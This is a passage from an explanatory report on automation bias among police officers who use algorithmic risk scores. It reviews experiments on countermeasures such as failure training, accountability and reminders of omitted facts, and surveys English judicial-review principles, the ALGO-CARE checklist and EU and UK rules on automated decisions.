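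Officers' opinions would be a poor guide for choosing a design. Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex, and those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The steps also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The share who solved the whole task despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% in that group and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

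Telling people to check seems to achieve very little. *Automation*, a NASA report by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights alone or in pairs. The computer missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, which accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but this had no effect on how often they missed events or followed wrong instructions. It also made no significant difference whether students were told that they must check each instruction or only that they could.

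### Practice with failures

Some of Skitka's students also had a short lesson on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 among students with the usual instructions. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the lesson did not reduce omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate.

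People seem to learn more from experiencing an aid's failures than from hearing about them, but the lesson may not carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were just as complacent about the diagnoses and just as likely to follow wrong ones.

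Another experiment of the same size measured how much information participants looked up before accepting the aid's diagnosis, which most trials leave out. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked significantly more, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Those who checked too little were also more likely to follow false diagnoses.

A course for custody officers would therefore need at least two kinds of case, those in which the officer has to find the fact that undermines a "low" score, as with the Durham suspect who had six entries on a national database, and those in which that fact is already in the file. It should also include cases in which the score was right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affect users more than experience of a reliable aid does, so a course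 made up of the algorithm's worst mistakes could teach officers to ignore it.

### Answering for a decision

In Skitka's research, students who thought the computer had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that holding people accountable for their decisions might reduce errors, but the results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance. But accountability made no significant difference to the professional pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues, perhaps because they already felt responsible.

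Accuracy can also depend on what people are held accountable for. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, those held accountable for their results were more accurate than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for method did help people share knowledge, and police managers might prefer it because a good decision can end badly.

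A police force can't simply copy the tournament, because forecasters make many predictions and their bad luck averages out, whereas a custody officer may be judged on the one released suspect who kills someone. Being judged this way encourages officers to keep every "high" rating, whatever else they know. Reviewing an officer's reasoning across a sample of cases, including those that ended well, would reduce this pressure, though nobody has shown that it improves police decisions.

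### Showing what the score leaves out

Showing officers a list of the facts an algorithm leaves out might make them less likely to neglect those facts or to count the others twice. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such a list with 664 people who predicted house prices (*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, 2022). Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. One group was not told this, a second was told at the start which three facts the model lacked, and a third was told at the start and also saw a reminder beside every house.

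With constant reminders, experienced participants relied more on a combination of the prediction and the missing facts, whereas many would otherwise have discounted the model. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the most informative missing fact, the quality of the house's materials. But neither group became significantly more accurate than participants without a notice. The single notice at the start made less experienced participants less accurate, perhaps because they knew that something was missing but not how much to adjust for it.

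The task may have left little room for improvement. With only eight facts on the screen and the real price shown after each of 12 practice houses, even people without a notice learned to use the missing facts. A custody officer has far more to read and gets almost no feedback, so reminders might help more in a police station, or officers might overlook them.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports better results. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. This raised their prediction error by 20–61%. Showing them which variables the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. Another method, which encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it didn't have, reduced the error by 34%.

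That second method is the most direct remedy for double counting. An officer would start from the score, identify any facts they know that the algorithm did not use, and adjust only for those. The method depends on officers knowing how much a new fact matters, which the weaker judges in the bail study misjudged.

A list of a score's omissions can include only those that somebody foresaw. It might prompt officers to check neighbouring forces' records, but it would not include a rough sleeper filling in housing forms. Officers could come to treat the list as complete, which would narrow their search in a new way. Some may dismiss the score altogether, like the participant who said that the model's predictions did not help "especially since they were missing information".

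### Written reasons and a second signature

Spain requires officers to give written reasons for changing a score, but not for accepting it. Requiring reasons for both would make the two choices take similar effort, and might help officers notice when the score is their only reason. No trial in this report tested this rule on its own, and officers could soon learn to write a stock phrase, as Kentucky judges did with "flight risk". A more specific question, such as which sources other than the score the officer checked, would produce an answer that a supervisor could compare with the search log.

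A supervisor who reviews an officer's decision can make the same mistake as the officer. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. The student acting as co-pilot was supposed to help monitor the flight but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, much as a police supervisor has other cases. People may also try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone.

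If officers need approval only to override the score, accepting it becomes the easier choice. In Allegheny County, requiring approval to close flagged cases may have encouraged needless investigations in the same way. A force could instead send supervisors a random sample of all decisions and have them read each file before seeing the score. This would make the second opinion more independent but take more of the supervisors' time.

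### Proposals for police training

The countermeasures most specific to police have not yet been tested. *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias* (Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer, 2025) describes a cycle in which an AI tool gives officers biased information, the officers treat people differently because of it, and their reports feed the bias back into the tool. The paper proposes training and small changes to working practices to encourage officers to think more deliberately, approach people with empathy, find out how others see the situation, and write detailed reports.

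The last two address narrowing most directly. An officer who asks a victim for her own account may learn something that the form does not cover, and can pass it on to the next reader in a detailed report. But this is only a proposal, and the NASA experiment is a reason for caution, because an instruction to check every time was just as sensible and had no effect.

### What English law requires

A person affected by a police decision in England can ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Judges don't rule on whether the officer's forecast was accurate. Three long-standing principles matter more:

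- *Relevant considerations.* Legislation requires a decision-maker to consider some matters, either expressly or by implication, and forbids others. The rest are optional unless it would be irrational to leave them out. The decision-maker also chooses how much weight to give each one, again within the limits of rationality.
- *Reasonable inquiry.* In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about school reorganisation, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.
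- *Fettering of discretion.* A public body may have a general rule but must not apply it so rigidly that it ignores the individual case. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused grants for any item that cost less than £25, although the company had spent millions on cylinders at about £20 each. The Lords allowed the rule because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

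These principles cover some forms of narrowing much better than others. An officer who releases a suspect on a "low" score without checking an easily accessible database may have failed to make reasonable inquiries. An officer who refuses to hear about a suspect's disabled parent because "high means custody" has fettered their discretion. But an officer who reads a threatening message and gives it too little weight has probably acted lawfully, unless the decision was irrational. No principle specifically forbids counting the same fact twice.

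Oswald and colleagues wrote that HART would not "fetter the options available" to custody officers. Officers did keep every option, but fettering also depends on whether they are willing to use them. An officer who can choose any outcome but always follows the score may still be applying a rigid rule.

### ALGO-CARE and national police guidance

To help forces deal with such problems before they adopt an algorithm, Oswald and colleagues proposed a checklist called ALGO-CARE:

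| Heading | Main questions for the force |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the discretion to decide? |
| Lawful | Is the use necessary and proportionate for a policing purpose? |
| Granularity | Is the output detailed enough, and are the data good enough? |
| Ownership | Can the force inspect and change the software? |
| Challengeable | Can people learn of its use, and can auditors check it for bias? |
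| Accuracy | Can the force check accuracy periodically and justify the errors? |
| Responsible | Is the use fair, transparent and in the public interest? |
| Explainable | Can someone explain the rules and the effect of each factor? |

HART's own results show the value of periodic checks. Its estimated accuracy was 68.5% when the developers built it, but 62.8% on custody events from 2013. Among people who went on to commit a serious offence, the share it correctly rated "high" fell from 72.6% to 52.7%.

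The checklist was part of a broader idea that Oswald and colleagues call "experimental" proportionality. Forces could use an unproven algorithm for a limited time and under controls while they found out whether its benefits justified the interference with people's rights. Some decisions, such as those affecting the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial, might have to be excluded. If assessing the risk that a partner will kill a victim counts as a decision affecting the right to life, that exclusion could rule out tools like VioGén.

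British police also have the *AI Playbook for Policing* and a *Responsible AI Checklist for Policing*, both from 2025. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that the playbook directs forces to identify which groups a tool could affect differently and to make sure that evaluations capture racial disparities. But such guidelines give little detail on how to carry out these evaluations, and forces rarely do or publish them. Police forces, unlike central government departments, do not have to publish records of the algorithms they use, and by 2025 only two police records had appeared.

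### Automated decisions and the EU AI Act

European data protection law distinguishes between decisions that software makes alone and those that involve a person. Under Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data, member states must prohibit decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions but must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

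It is unclear how much an officer must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, not the police directive, but the wording of the two is similar. The ruling suggests that an officer's click of approval may not be enough to make a decision more than solely automated.

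Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act also lets police automate more of their significant decisions than before, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved, if they provide safeguards such as telling the person affected and letting them challenge the decision. An officer who merely clicks "accept" could put the force in breach, because the force would probably not have provided safeguards for a decision it believed a person had made.

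Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or override that output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes police tools that assess someone's risk of offending or of becoming a victim. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend.

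The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes police tools (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act as passed in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues note that the technical standards meant to explain how to comply are overdue (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026).

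The Act may not cover Spain's VioGén-2. It does not apply to software that only carries out rules written by people, and VioGén-2 uses no machine learning. A court might still decide that the system counts as AI if its designers derived the weights from data.

### Would these rules detect an officer who approves every score?

Judicial review would probably not reveal that an officer had approved 1,000 scores in a row. A claimant normally has to act within three months, and a victim sent home without protection may not know that there was a score. Even if she brought a case, the judge would be reviewing one decision to agree with the software, which is not suspicious in itself. The other 999 approvals might be the best evidence that the officer had fettered their discretion, but somebody would have to ask for them.

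The officer would also satisfy the ALGO-CARE question about discretion, because they were always free to disagree. Under the data protection rules, a long run of approvals could help show that human involvement was not meaningful. But the rules rightly set no maximum acceptance rate, because a high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The AI Act would make automation bias somewhat easier to detect. Organisations using high-risk systems must monitor them and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Those logs might show that an officer approved 1,000 scores, but they need not show whether the officer opened another database or phoned a neighbour. A force could also meet much of its duty under the Act with a training course and an override button. The ICO's advice to record what reviewers considered addresses the problem more directly, but someone still has to check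 those records against what officers did. All these rules therefore depend on forces testing their own officers, for example with planted errors, and none sets a standard that officers must meet in such a test.

### Whether to use a score at all

Countermeasures and oversight rules assume that a police force should use the score at all. At a workshop that Jorgensen and colleagues held in Britain, many participants rejected that assumption for scores that predict reoffending. The 30 participants were 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics. They worked in mixed groups and rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, focusing particularly on racial bias.

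Two groups gave no rating for reoffending prediction, and the other four called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, partly because arrest records may reflect biased policing and partly because they doubted that a prediction would prevent any offences. Participants suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work. An officer who asked that would look for many of the facts that HART left out.

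The groups disagreed about tools that predict who will become a victim. Two rated them unacceptable, three rated them medium risk, and one gave no rating. Supporters valued a "second voice" that might reduce officers' own bias, provided that officers also considered other factors and remained accountable. Critics worried that officers would rely too much on the tools, and that the tools would repeat the stereotype that Black women are less vulnerable.

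Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so the participants do not represent the public or the police as a whole. People who refuse to work with the police were probably missing. The groups conditionally accepted most of the 13 uses of technology, including live facial recognition for finding people suspected of serious crimes, so they were not hostile to technology in general.
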